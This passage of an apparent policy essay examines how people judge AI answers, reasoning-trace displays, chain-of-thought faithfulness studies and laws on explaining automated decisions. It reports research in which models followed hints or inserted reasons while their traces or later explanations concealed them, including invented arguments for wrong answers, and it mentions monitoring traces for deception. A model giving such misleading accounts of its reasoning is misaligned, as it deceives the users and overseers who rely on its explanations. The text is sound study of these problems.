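People learned which assistants to trust only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the assistant that had been wrong talked 48% of people out of a right answer, even though they had been about 95% confident in it on average. The more reliable assistant did the same to 38%, which is not clearly different.

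Feedback also made people more likely to accept a reliable assistant's mistakes. In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong on the final question. Feedback reduced the share of people misled by the unreliable assistant from 48% to 21%, but raised the share misled by the reliable one from 38% to 67%. People had good reason to trust an assistant that had been right four times, but a track record of general reliability is little help in judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

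Participants without feedback were still somewhat sensitive to errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, assistants who disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for right answers and 48% of the time when arguing for wrong ones. Participants often resisted a false claim but then trusted the same assistant as much as before. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

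The experiment was artificial in some ways. The assistants argued for wrong answers because they were told to, and might be less persuasive when they make ordinary mistakes. Participants earned nothing for being right, and they got little experience from five short conversations. But they received immediate and certain feedback, and feedback in everyday use is usually worse. Someone who follows an AI's advice on a job application and is turned down may never know whether the advice was the reason.

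### Human advisers and true arguments

In the fourth experiment, people discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and each adviser had to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. On the final question, AI advisers with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, compared with 51% for human advisers with the same record.

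This doesn't mean that people trust AI more than human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants. They often had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Some supported right answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Poor explanations may be why listeners gave them little credit for being right. It would be much fairer to compare the AI with an expert, such as an accountant defending a tax calculation.

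Jones and colleagues also looked at whether true arguments persuade better than false ones, as supporters of debate hope. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that may be due to chance. The researchers also pooled conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer beforehand, and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

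The advantage came mainly from people who were confident and right, which made them hard to talk out of their answer. People asking about an unfamiliar subject are rarely both. Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The advantage also seems to require a conversation. When the assistant in the third experiment gave answers without reasons, people were no more likely to accept true ones than false ones. Discussion may therefore expose weaknesses in a false argument, but mostly to people who already know something about the question.

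### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Many participants in these conversations let the assistant change their minds even though they had already given their own answers. Some designers ask people to answer first, hoping they will think for themselves. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. Others make users wait for the AI's advice or request it.

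Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021 with decisions about the nutritional content of meals. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with these designs than with simple explanations, but they also accepted fewer right ones, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome for users.

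More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people presumably most need a push to think, so a design that works only for others would be much less useful.

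Experiments that had people answer first for other reasons suggest that answering first gives limited protection. In Chen and colleagues' hiring task, people first decided alone but still agreed with the AI nearly 90% of the time on the first 20 candidates. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when a single adviser argued against them. But everyone in these experiments answered first, so the results don't show how many more people would have accepted a wrong answer if they had seen it straight away.

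Answering first probably helps most when people know enough to form a useful opinion. A patient who writes down an allergy before reading the AI's advice may be less likely to forget it, but someone who doesn't know a tax rule can only record a guess. Another approach is to show part of the AI's solution and let people work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers with partial solutions than with no explanation, but complete solutions worked even better. Holding back reasoning to make people think may also hide steps they could have checked.

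## What products display, whether it is accurate, and how people use it

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what people read, but in real products the provider chooses. The largest American companies mostly display a summary of the reasoning trace or nothing. A summary can help users only if they open it and it still contains something that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

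### What the main products show

In the Claude app, a timer runs while the model works, and an expandable "Thinking" section appears above the answer. Users can click on it to see a summary of the reasoning, according to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Sometimes Anthropic's safety systems flag the reasoning as a possible risk, and the display stops partway with a message that the rest is unavailable.

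Many people use Claude through products other companies have built on it, and they may see less of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the newest models send those companies no reasoning text by default. Developers must request a summary if they want one, and the model may refuse if asked to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. A firm that offers a tax assistant might therefore show its customers no reasoning because nobody changed the default.

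OpenAI's November 2026 help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how users choose how much the model thinks, but not what reasoning they will see. Paying users have a slider, and free users can select "Think" for harder questions. Free users who don't select it may get an answer produced with little reasoning, which leaves little to display. OpenAI lets developers request a summary of the reasoning for some models, but not the full trace. ChatGPT also showed users a summary when o1 came out in 2024.

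Google's Gemini models likewise provide only a summary. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model for anyone to download, so people who run it themselves can read the full trace. DeepSeek's own chat app also displayed the trace when R1 came out in January 2025. Researchers who test full traces on readers often use R1, presumably for this reason, so their results describe a display that most users of American products never see.

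### The reasons companies give

In September 2024, OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's full trace, which Willison recorded at the time: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. OpenAI thought monitoring required a trace that it had not trained to be polite or to follow company policy, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text.

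In February 2025, Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking in raw form. One reason it gave was trust, because watching the model think "makes it easier to understand and check its answers". A few months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic began sending developers summaries instead, and said the purpose was "preventing misuse".

In April 2026, Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, gave a simpler reason for hiding its thinking: "most people don't look at it". Leaving out the summaries also makes the tool respond faster. Several programmers who replied suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output. That motive would fit both "preventing misuse" and OpenAI's "competitive advantage".

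Apart from OpenAI's mention of user experience, none of the reasons for withholding traces concerns their effect on readers. A company may therefore withhold a trace that would have helped users, and its decision to do so is not evidence of whether traces help or mislead them.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can yet determine why a large model gave an answer by inspecting its internals, so researchers create cases where they already know part of the reason. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint added, and pick out the cases where the model switched to the answer in the hint. If the reasoning trace doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that influenced the answer.

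In April 2025, Anthropic reported such an experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. On average, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For the troubling hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

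The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. The length matters because Steyvers and colleagues found that readers tend to be more confident after a longer explanation.

Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints over 99% of the time, but in most of these settings, under 2% of their traces mentioned the hint. The traces often contained invented arguments for the wrong answer instead. In one example, a medical question asks which of four things raises the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. In its trace, the model first favours the right answer, obesity, then abruptly switches to fish. A layperson who knows nothing about cancer might notice the switch, but only if they saw the full trace or a very careful summary.

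These rates are out of date because both models are old, and they came from contrived hints and multiple-choice questions. Current models still follow such hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. For most commercial models, outsiders can now run the test only on summaries of the reasoning trace. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the trace also left it out.

METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that researchers should treat a chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace, as a scratchpad rather than a story about the model's reasoning. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need notes to compare ten clauses in a lease, and those notes are then likely to show much of how it reached its answer. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks might force models to reveal more. But in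 its own experiment, traces were less faithful on the harder questions, though even those may not have been hard enough to need written reasoning.

### Inserting reasons into a trace

In a hint test, researchers change the question and check whether the trace mentions the change. They can also change the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of the second test Thought Injection.

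The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item almost always appears (here, Einstein). They began the model's trace with a reason to leave that item out and let the model continue. The extreme reasons were absurdly hostile, such as avoiding Einstein because he was human and "I hate human". The plausible ones were milder, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned the missing item. They did this 100 times per request for each kind of reason, with three models whose traces anyone can read.

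| Model | Lists with the usual item, extreme reason | Lists with the usual item, plausible reason | Later mentioned the extreme reason | Later mentioned the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models included the usual item in over 99% of their lists. The inserted text had a large effect, which is good evidence that a trace can shape the answer. But when the researchers asked for an explanation, the models seldom gave the inserted reason, especially if it was extreme. For example, one explanation for leaving out Einstein was that the list focused on a diversity of fields.

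DeepSeek-R1's rates are low partly because they appear to be shares of all 100 attempts, including those where Einstein was on the list and there was no omission to explain. With plausible reasons, R1 left out the usual item in only 56.4% of its lists. If all its mentions of the reason came from those lists, the rate would be about 63% instead of 35%. For extreme reasons, the rate would be only about 7% even with this adjustment.

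Hao and colleagues see the results as a warning about trusting models' explanations of themselves. A user who read the full trace would have seen the sentence about hating humans, but in its after-the-fact explanation the model gave a respectable reason instead. A full trace may therefore expose a bad reason that a later explanation conceals, although the experiment cannot show how often models write down their reasons when nobody inserts them.

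### What a summary can lose

A summary may omit what influenced the answer even if the trace mentions it. Suppose traces mention the decisive hint 39% of the time, as R1's did in 2025, and summaries keep four out of five of those mentions. People who read the summaries would see the hint mentioned about 31% of the time.

A summary can also omit details that would help a reader, whether or not the trace is faithful. The tenant's trace included a false start with the rule for yearly leases. Someone who rents by the month might see that and wonder which rule the final answer uses, but would have no reason to wonder if the summary gave only the final rule.

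The summary of reasoning that Claude's users see is written by a different model from the one that answers their question. Anthropic writes that the summary "preserves the key ideas". This may well be true for a programmer who wants to know which approach the model took, but a tenant may care most about a doubt that takes up one line in a long trace. Outsiders cannot check the summaries, because Anthropic doesn't release the traces behind them.

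Summaries can also come back empty. A reply in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, confirmed that this was happening with three models for anyone who had chosen the "concise" setting. Users would probably notice a blank panel, but a summary that leaves out one doubtful step looks complete, and readers found omissions the hardest of the planted errors to notice.

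### Unfaithful reasoning can still be sound

Whether a trace is faithful does not determine whether it is right. The table shows four possible traces for a case where the tenant's question mentions that a friend thinks the notice period is 60 days.

| | The argument is sound | The argument is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is faithful | It quotes the right section of the statute, which led the model to its answer | It gives the friend's opinion as the reason for the answer, which is true |
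| The trace is unfaithful | It quotes the right section, but the friend's opinion decided the answer | It misquotes the statute to support the friend's number |

A tenant who looks up the statute can accept the answer in both cases where the argument is sound. The statute specifies 60 days, and the tenant's rights are the same even if the model would have answered 60 anyway. People can check whether an argument is sound without knowing what happened inside the model.

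Faithfulness becomes important when the tenant can't check the argument. They might take careful-looking reasoning as a sign that the system worked carefully, even if the friend's opinion decided the answer. A faithful trace would show the friend's influence, which the tenant could recognise as a bad reason without legal training. It would also give them reason to doubt later answers, since a model that follows a friend's correct guess may also follow a wrong one.

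Unfaithful reasoning can also make a right answer look wrong. Hao and colleagues cite 2025 research by Iván Arcuschin and others in which models silently corrected mistakes in their reasoning, so the written steps contained errors that didn't carry over to the answer. Readers who spot such an error may reject a right answer, as some people did in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

### How well people think they can judge answers

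*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and checking what other people had said. The questionnaire's seven methods did not include reading the model's reasoning, so the survey can't show how common that is.

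About 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Around 80% recalled at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Both figures depend on what people notice, because someone who accepts every plausible mistake will remember few of them and may feel confident in their ability to judge answers.

An experiment the researchers ran the following month suggests that this confidence was too high. Each of 5,151 people studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. One of the wrong answers recommended starting the drug at five times the correct dose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63.

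Most participants also saw a label expressing high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The label therefore influenced their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

Only the physics answer showed its working, so it is the part of the experiment closest to displayed reasoning. The right version divided force by mass to get the acceleration, and the wrong one multiplied them. Anyone who remembered or looked up the formula could have found the mistake. Yet among people who saw confidence labels, the gap between right and wrong answers was not clearly different for physics than for the other two topics. The topics differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the working didn't help.

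Other participants saw source icons with the answer. These changed ratings only slightly, but participants could not open the sources, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people do. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer made a clear difference to trust. Among people who had seen a confidence label, average trust fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer, and by more if the label had expressed high confidence. It rose by 0.45 points after a right answer.

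The researchers had earlier interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, and their answers suggest why a confidence label might mislead. Some took "85% confident" to mean the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One person believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each misunderstanding is, but even a fairly rare one could do real harm if it leads someone to skip a check.

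### How people rate full traces

Readers tend to dislike full traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people answers to questions about when events happened. Each person also read one of four kinds of reasoning: R1's full traces, summaries by GPT-4o-mini, after-the-fact explanations by GPT-4o-mini, or steps that a simple program generated by picking the relevant facts out of a passage. People rated the reasoning and their own effort from 1 to 5.

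| | Full trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Steps from the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "There were no major gaps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

In the second row, readers saw fewer gaps in the summaries, even though the researchers had asked for under 100 words, which must have left out most of the trace. Readers may have meant that a summary reads smoothly from one point to the next. A reader who has not seen the original cannot know what is missing.

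People also gave the program's steps 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, even though the steps were not a record of any model's thinking. High ratings can show that text is clear, but not that it is faithful to a model's reasoning. The study also did not ask people to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't conflict with Palod and colleagues' finding that full traces did at least as well as summaries. Lim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the formats people prefer and those that help them find errors.

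Better layout could make full traces less tiring to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide a trace into labelled stages and summarise each one. Readers see the stages as nested boxes or a timeline and can open any part to read the original words, which limits what a summary can hide.

The study's 18 participants, some with no background in computing, used both layouts and plain text. They understood the model's reasoning better with either layout than with plain text, and found that it took less effort. The researchers measured comprehension, effort and confidence, so it is unknown whether the layouts would also help people catch more wrong answers. A system like this needs the model's full reasoning trace, which most American providers do not release.

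Studies of AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, give some reason for caution. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a review, describes three user studies in which people found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The amount of text is part of the difficulty. The 12 researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) had agents that ran for anywhere from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. They reported that the written plans did not cover all the choices the agents made along the way.

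### How often people open the reasoning

No provider appears to have published figures on how often users open a reasoning panel. Cherny's remark that most people don't look is the closest thing to usage data, but it included no numbers and was about programmers, who can run the code instead of reading the reasoning.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, found that 67.0% of survey respondents said they check an agent's reasoning trace, logs or record of actions, and 73.9% said they review its changes by hand. The 67.0% figure doesn't show how many people read the reasoning itself, because it also includes those who check only logs or records of actions, and it doesn't show how often people check.

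Both accounts may be true. Suppose 100 people each ask an AI 20 questions a week, and 67 of them open the reasoning once. Then 67% of users check the reasoning, but about 97% of the reasoning goes unread. This pattern is consistent with *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, which describes interviews with 17 developers who said they oversee agents by spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

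Self-reports can show what people believe a label means, what they find tiring and what they would like to have. For example, heise online's *Apple Study* reports that people preferred transparent agents to more powerful ones whose workings they could not see. But people can value the ability to look without often using it, and they cannot report the mistakes they missed. To learn whether reading the reasoning improves people's decisions, researchers would need both logs of what people open and answers already known to be right or wrong.

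The programmers who replied to Cherny described a use for reasoning that these studies did not test. One often noticed, while reading Claude's thinking, that the original request was missing an instruction. Another stopped Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction. A third had seen confusing reasoning followed by the correct action, so the reasoning was not always a reliable guide.

Non-experts could probably use reasoning in the first of these ways too. A tenant who knows nothing about housing law still knows whether their lease is monthly or yearly. If the summary shows that the model assumed a yearly lease, the tenant can correct it and ask again. This requires no legal judgement and works even if the trace is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. However, the summary has to include the assumption, and the tenant has to open the summary.

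## Laws on explaining AI decisions, and what disclosure rules would fit the evidence

A tenant can correct a wrong assumption only if the provider chooses to display it. Some laws limit that choice by requiring companies to explain what their software has decided or recommended. Three of the main examples are EU law on personal data and AI, American law on medical software, and American law on credit. None of them requires anyone to show a reasoning trace.

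### The EU's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitles people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation".

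The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, how it had reached the result. The firm replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that heard the case, the firm's disclosures even suggested that her credit was good.

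That court appointed an expert, who thought the woman needed much more: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. To check that this information was accurate, she would also need a list of scores from the same formula for the six months before and after her own.

The CJEU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result.

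The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. A language model's after-the-fact explanation could be clear and still fail this requirement, as when models gave a respectable reason for leaving Einstein off a list. Companies that let a large model make such decisions may struggle to comply, since nobody can yet fully determine why these models give the answers they do.

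If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this process as in camera (private) proceedings.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 13* (official text as amended in July 2026), providers must give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what may make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Providers don't have to give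 this information to the people whose job or benefit applications the system assesses.

Those people have a separate right under the European Commission's *Article 86* to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions a human makes based on an AI's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

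In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed much of the EU's AI Act. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and toys. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no system until December 2027. This is an inference from the dates, and a court might read the Act differently.

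### Software advice for doctors and for patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

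The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. This nonbinding guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version from earlier that month, and the FDA still listed it as final in September. To meet the fourth condition, developers should identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and report the results of clinical studies. The software should also alert the doctor if patient data are missing or look wrong.

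One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. A doctor can check each of these. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition however well it explains its recommendations, because the FDA expects people to rely too much on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider anything else.

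The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overload, which fits the experiments fairly well. But it says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, so a product can apparently qualify without evidence that doctors reject its wrong recommendations.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a medical device, even if it gives them the same explanation a clinician would get. An explanation can therefore replace FDA oversight only when the reader has medical training. Goldman would probably approve, since he doubts that novices can judge an expert's premises. Patients get less protection than this suggests, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software. The definition of a device also depends on the product's intended use, so the maker of a general chatbot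 can say that it isn't meant for diagnosis.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can simply list "length of residence". According to Regulation B's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

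In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, confirmed that they apply however complex the lender's model is. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders must give precise reasons even if their model is too opaque for them to identify those reasons. In effect, lenders shouldn't use a model to refuse people if they can't explain its refusals.

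The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular among the 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself, and notes that state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue.

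### Contesting a decision and relying on advice

The EU and credit rules are mainly for people who want to contest a decision about themselves. The FDA's fourth condition is for people deciding how much to rely on advice. These two groups need different information, so a display that helps one may not help the other.

The CJEU held that the main purpose of the GDPR right to an explanation is to let people give their views on an automated decision and challenge it. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, built on this in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (January 2026). It wants the EU to issue guidelines under which deployers explain significant decisions without being asked, in enough detail to support a complaint. It cites the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on their other rights. For example, someone with a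 right to correct errors has to be able to see them.

Laypeople can often use reasons of this kind because they concern their own lives. An applicant refused a loan for "length of employment" knows when they started their job. If the lender's records are wrong, the applicant can prove it without understanding credit scoring. But the stated reasons have to be the real reasons for the decision. If the lender actually refused the loan because of someone else's missed payment, an applicant who is told "length of employment" will contest the wrong thing.

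Someone using advice wants to know whether it is right. "Length of employment" may be a faithful reason for refusing a loan, but it doesn't show whether the lender's model predicts defaults well. Being told that an assistant is right on 92 of 100 similar questions could help a person decide whether to get a second opinion, but it gives them no grounds to contest a decision made about them from the assistant's output. Faithfulness is also less important for advice that a reader can check.

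### Would more text help?

All these rules depend on someone using the information, and the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that consumers will. In a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that mandated disclosure has failed in areas from mortgages to medical consent. It works only if lawmakers require the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. Each document may be too long to absorb, and people receive too many to pay much attention to any of them. In their view, simpler wording doesn't solve this because the decision itself is still complicated.

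There is good evidence that people skip some disclosures. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported, based on click data, that only one or two in a thousand shoppers at online software shops opened the licence agreement.

Reasoning traces could easily go unread too. If a trace takes five minutes to read and someone asks 20 questions a week, reading every trace takes an hour and 40 minutes a week. People do have more reason to read a trace than a licence agreement, because it concerns a question they have just asked.

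Ben-Shahar and Schneider also observe that people facing an unfamiliar decision usually want advice rather than data. A chatbot already gives them advice, but they lack a way to know how good its advice is on that kind of question. A single sentence might be enough to disclose this.

Other scholars think Ben-Shahar and Schneider give up on disclosure too soon. In a 2015 review of their book, the law professor Ryan Bubb argued that the best design for disclosure is still an open question. The CFPB's redesigned mortgage forms are some evidence for this, since people in its tests answered questions about a loan roughly 29% better with the new forms than with the old ones. But people who understand a loan better may not choose a better one, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider care about the choice.

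In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make. One of their examples is the hygiene letter grades displayed by Los Angeles restaurants. A 2003 study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. But in 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues found that southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the grades began, and that admissions fell similarly in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. This popular example therefore may not show that disclosure improved health.

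A better defence of disclosure is that it can help consumers who never read it. Journalists and advisers can read it for them, and a company may fix a problem before it has to publish an embarrassing figure. The debate seems to weigh more heavily against making companies show everyone full reasoning traces than against short statements for users or detailed records for specialists.

### Full traces and labelled summaries

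Six rules for deployed systems seem worth considering. Some already exist in law for professional users. The case for applying them to chatbots used by the public is inferred from the evidence, and neither the FDA nor the CJEU has proposed doing so.

One rule would require companies to show full traces. In its favour, Palod and colleagues found that people judged answers at least as well with full traces as with summaries of the same traces. But such a rule could make the traces less useful. OpenAI wants to monitor traces that it hasn't trained to be polite, and a company whose customers can read every trace has a reason to train its model to write presentable ones. Regulators would find it hard to check a company's promise not to do this. The experiment was also small, and few people seem likely to read the traces, so requiring them everywhere would be premature. A rule that services such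 as medical or benefits advice must let users open the trace would be easier to defend.

A weaker rule would let companies show summaries if they label them as summaries. The label might read: "Another model wrote this summary. It may leave out doubts and mistakes." Readers may need the reminder, since Bhambri and colleagues' participants saw fewer gaps in short summaries than in full traces. People may ignore the label or misunderstand it, as some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees misunderstood "85% confident". The label would still be worth having because it costs companies almost nothing and accurately describes what people are reading. But no experiment shows that such a label helps people reject wrong answers, so regulators shouldn't accept it in place of stronger protection.

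### Full records for people who can test them

Companies could keep complete records for auditors and opposing experts while giving users a shorter account. Courts already do something like this with expert evidence, where the opponent receives a full report and the jury hears a shorter version. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets likewise lets a regulator or judge see more than the person affected.

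EU regulators are also gaining access to records. Under the July 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data and explain their systems. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authorities that enforce the Act.

Jury research offers some support, since jurors became better at telling strong research from weak when an opposing expert demonstrated the flaws visually. The main worry is privacy, because conversations with a medical or benefits chatbot contain details of illnesses and debts. Providers could reduce the risk by removing names and deleting records after a fixed period. Most users will never have an expert to examine their conversations, but auditors can help even those who never complain by finding a mistake that recurs in thousands of conversations and would look like bad luck in any one of them.

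However, an auditor paid by the provider may not search for weak steps as hard as an opposing lawyer would. The rule would probably work better if consumer groups and advice charities could also examine records, at least for people who ask them to.

### Reliability figures and objections

Providers could tell users how often the system is right on the type of question they asked. Article 13 will require accuracy figures for deployers, and the FDA wants doctors to see validation results. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned which assistants to trust only when researchers told them the right answers, which suggests that ordinary users need accuracy figures too.

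The best argument against the rule comes from the same experiments, in which more people accepted an assistant's next mistake when it had a good record. But people who follow a reliable assistant will be right more often than people who ignore it, and a poor figure can prompt users to ask someone else. The categories need to be narrow, because a high average can hide a type of question that the system often gets wrong. Each figure needs a date, and the system needs a new test when the model changes. Someone other than the provider should choose the questions, because the provider could pick easy ones.

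Another rule would require the system to give the strongest reason its answer may be wrong. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they read arguments on both sides, although each group had only 25 people. A fluent model can argue against any answer, so the rule might just make people doubt everything. To reduce that risk, the rule could require an objection that the reader can check, and let the system report that it found none. A separate model might also be better at finding real faults than the one that wrote the answer. Even a good objection will make some people reject right answers, so the rule makes most sense where believing a wrong answer could do serious harm.

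### Testing displays on users

Finally, regulators could require companies to test a display on users before describing it as transparent. Asking users which display they like is not a reliable test, because in Lim and colleagues' experiment the most popular format was one of the worst for locating a faulty step.

The test would be of the display, so a company would not need to repeat it for every small model update. That matters because companies may object that models change every few months and tests take time. The test also need not be very large. Suppose people who see only the answer accept 80% of wrong answers, and the company hopes a new display will reduce this to 70%. By a standard calculation, a test with about 290 people in each group, each judging one wrong answer, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies could publish the acceptance rates for right and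 wrong answers so that others could work out the display's effect for a more accurate system. Companies would have to test again if a new model's mistakes were harder to spot.

### A benefits chatbot under each rule

Suppose a city offers a chatbot that advises residents on a rent supplement worth €2,400 a year. Households with more than €10,000 in savings don't qualify, but by law, money in a child's own account doesn't count toward that limit. A parent has €9,000 in savings, and their child has €3,000 in their own account. The chatbot adds the two together and wrongly answers that the family doesn't qualify.

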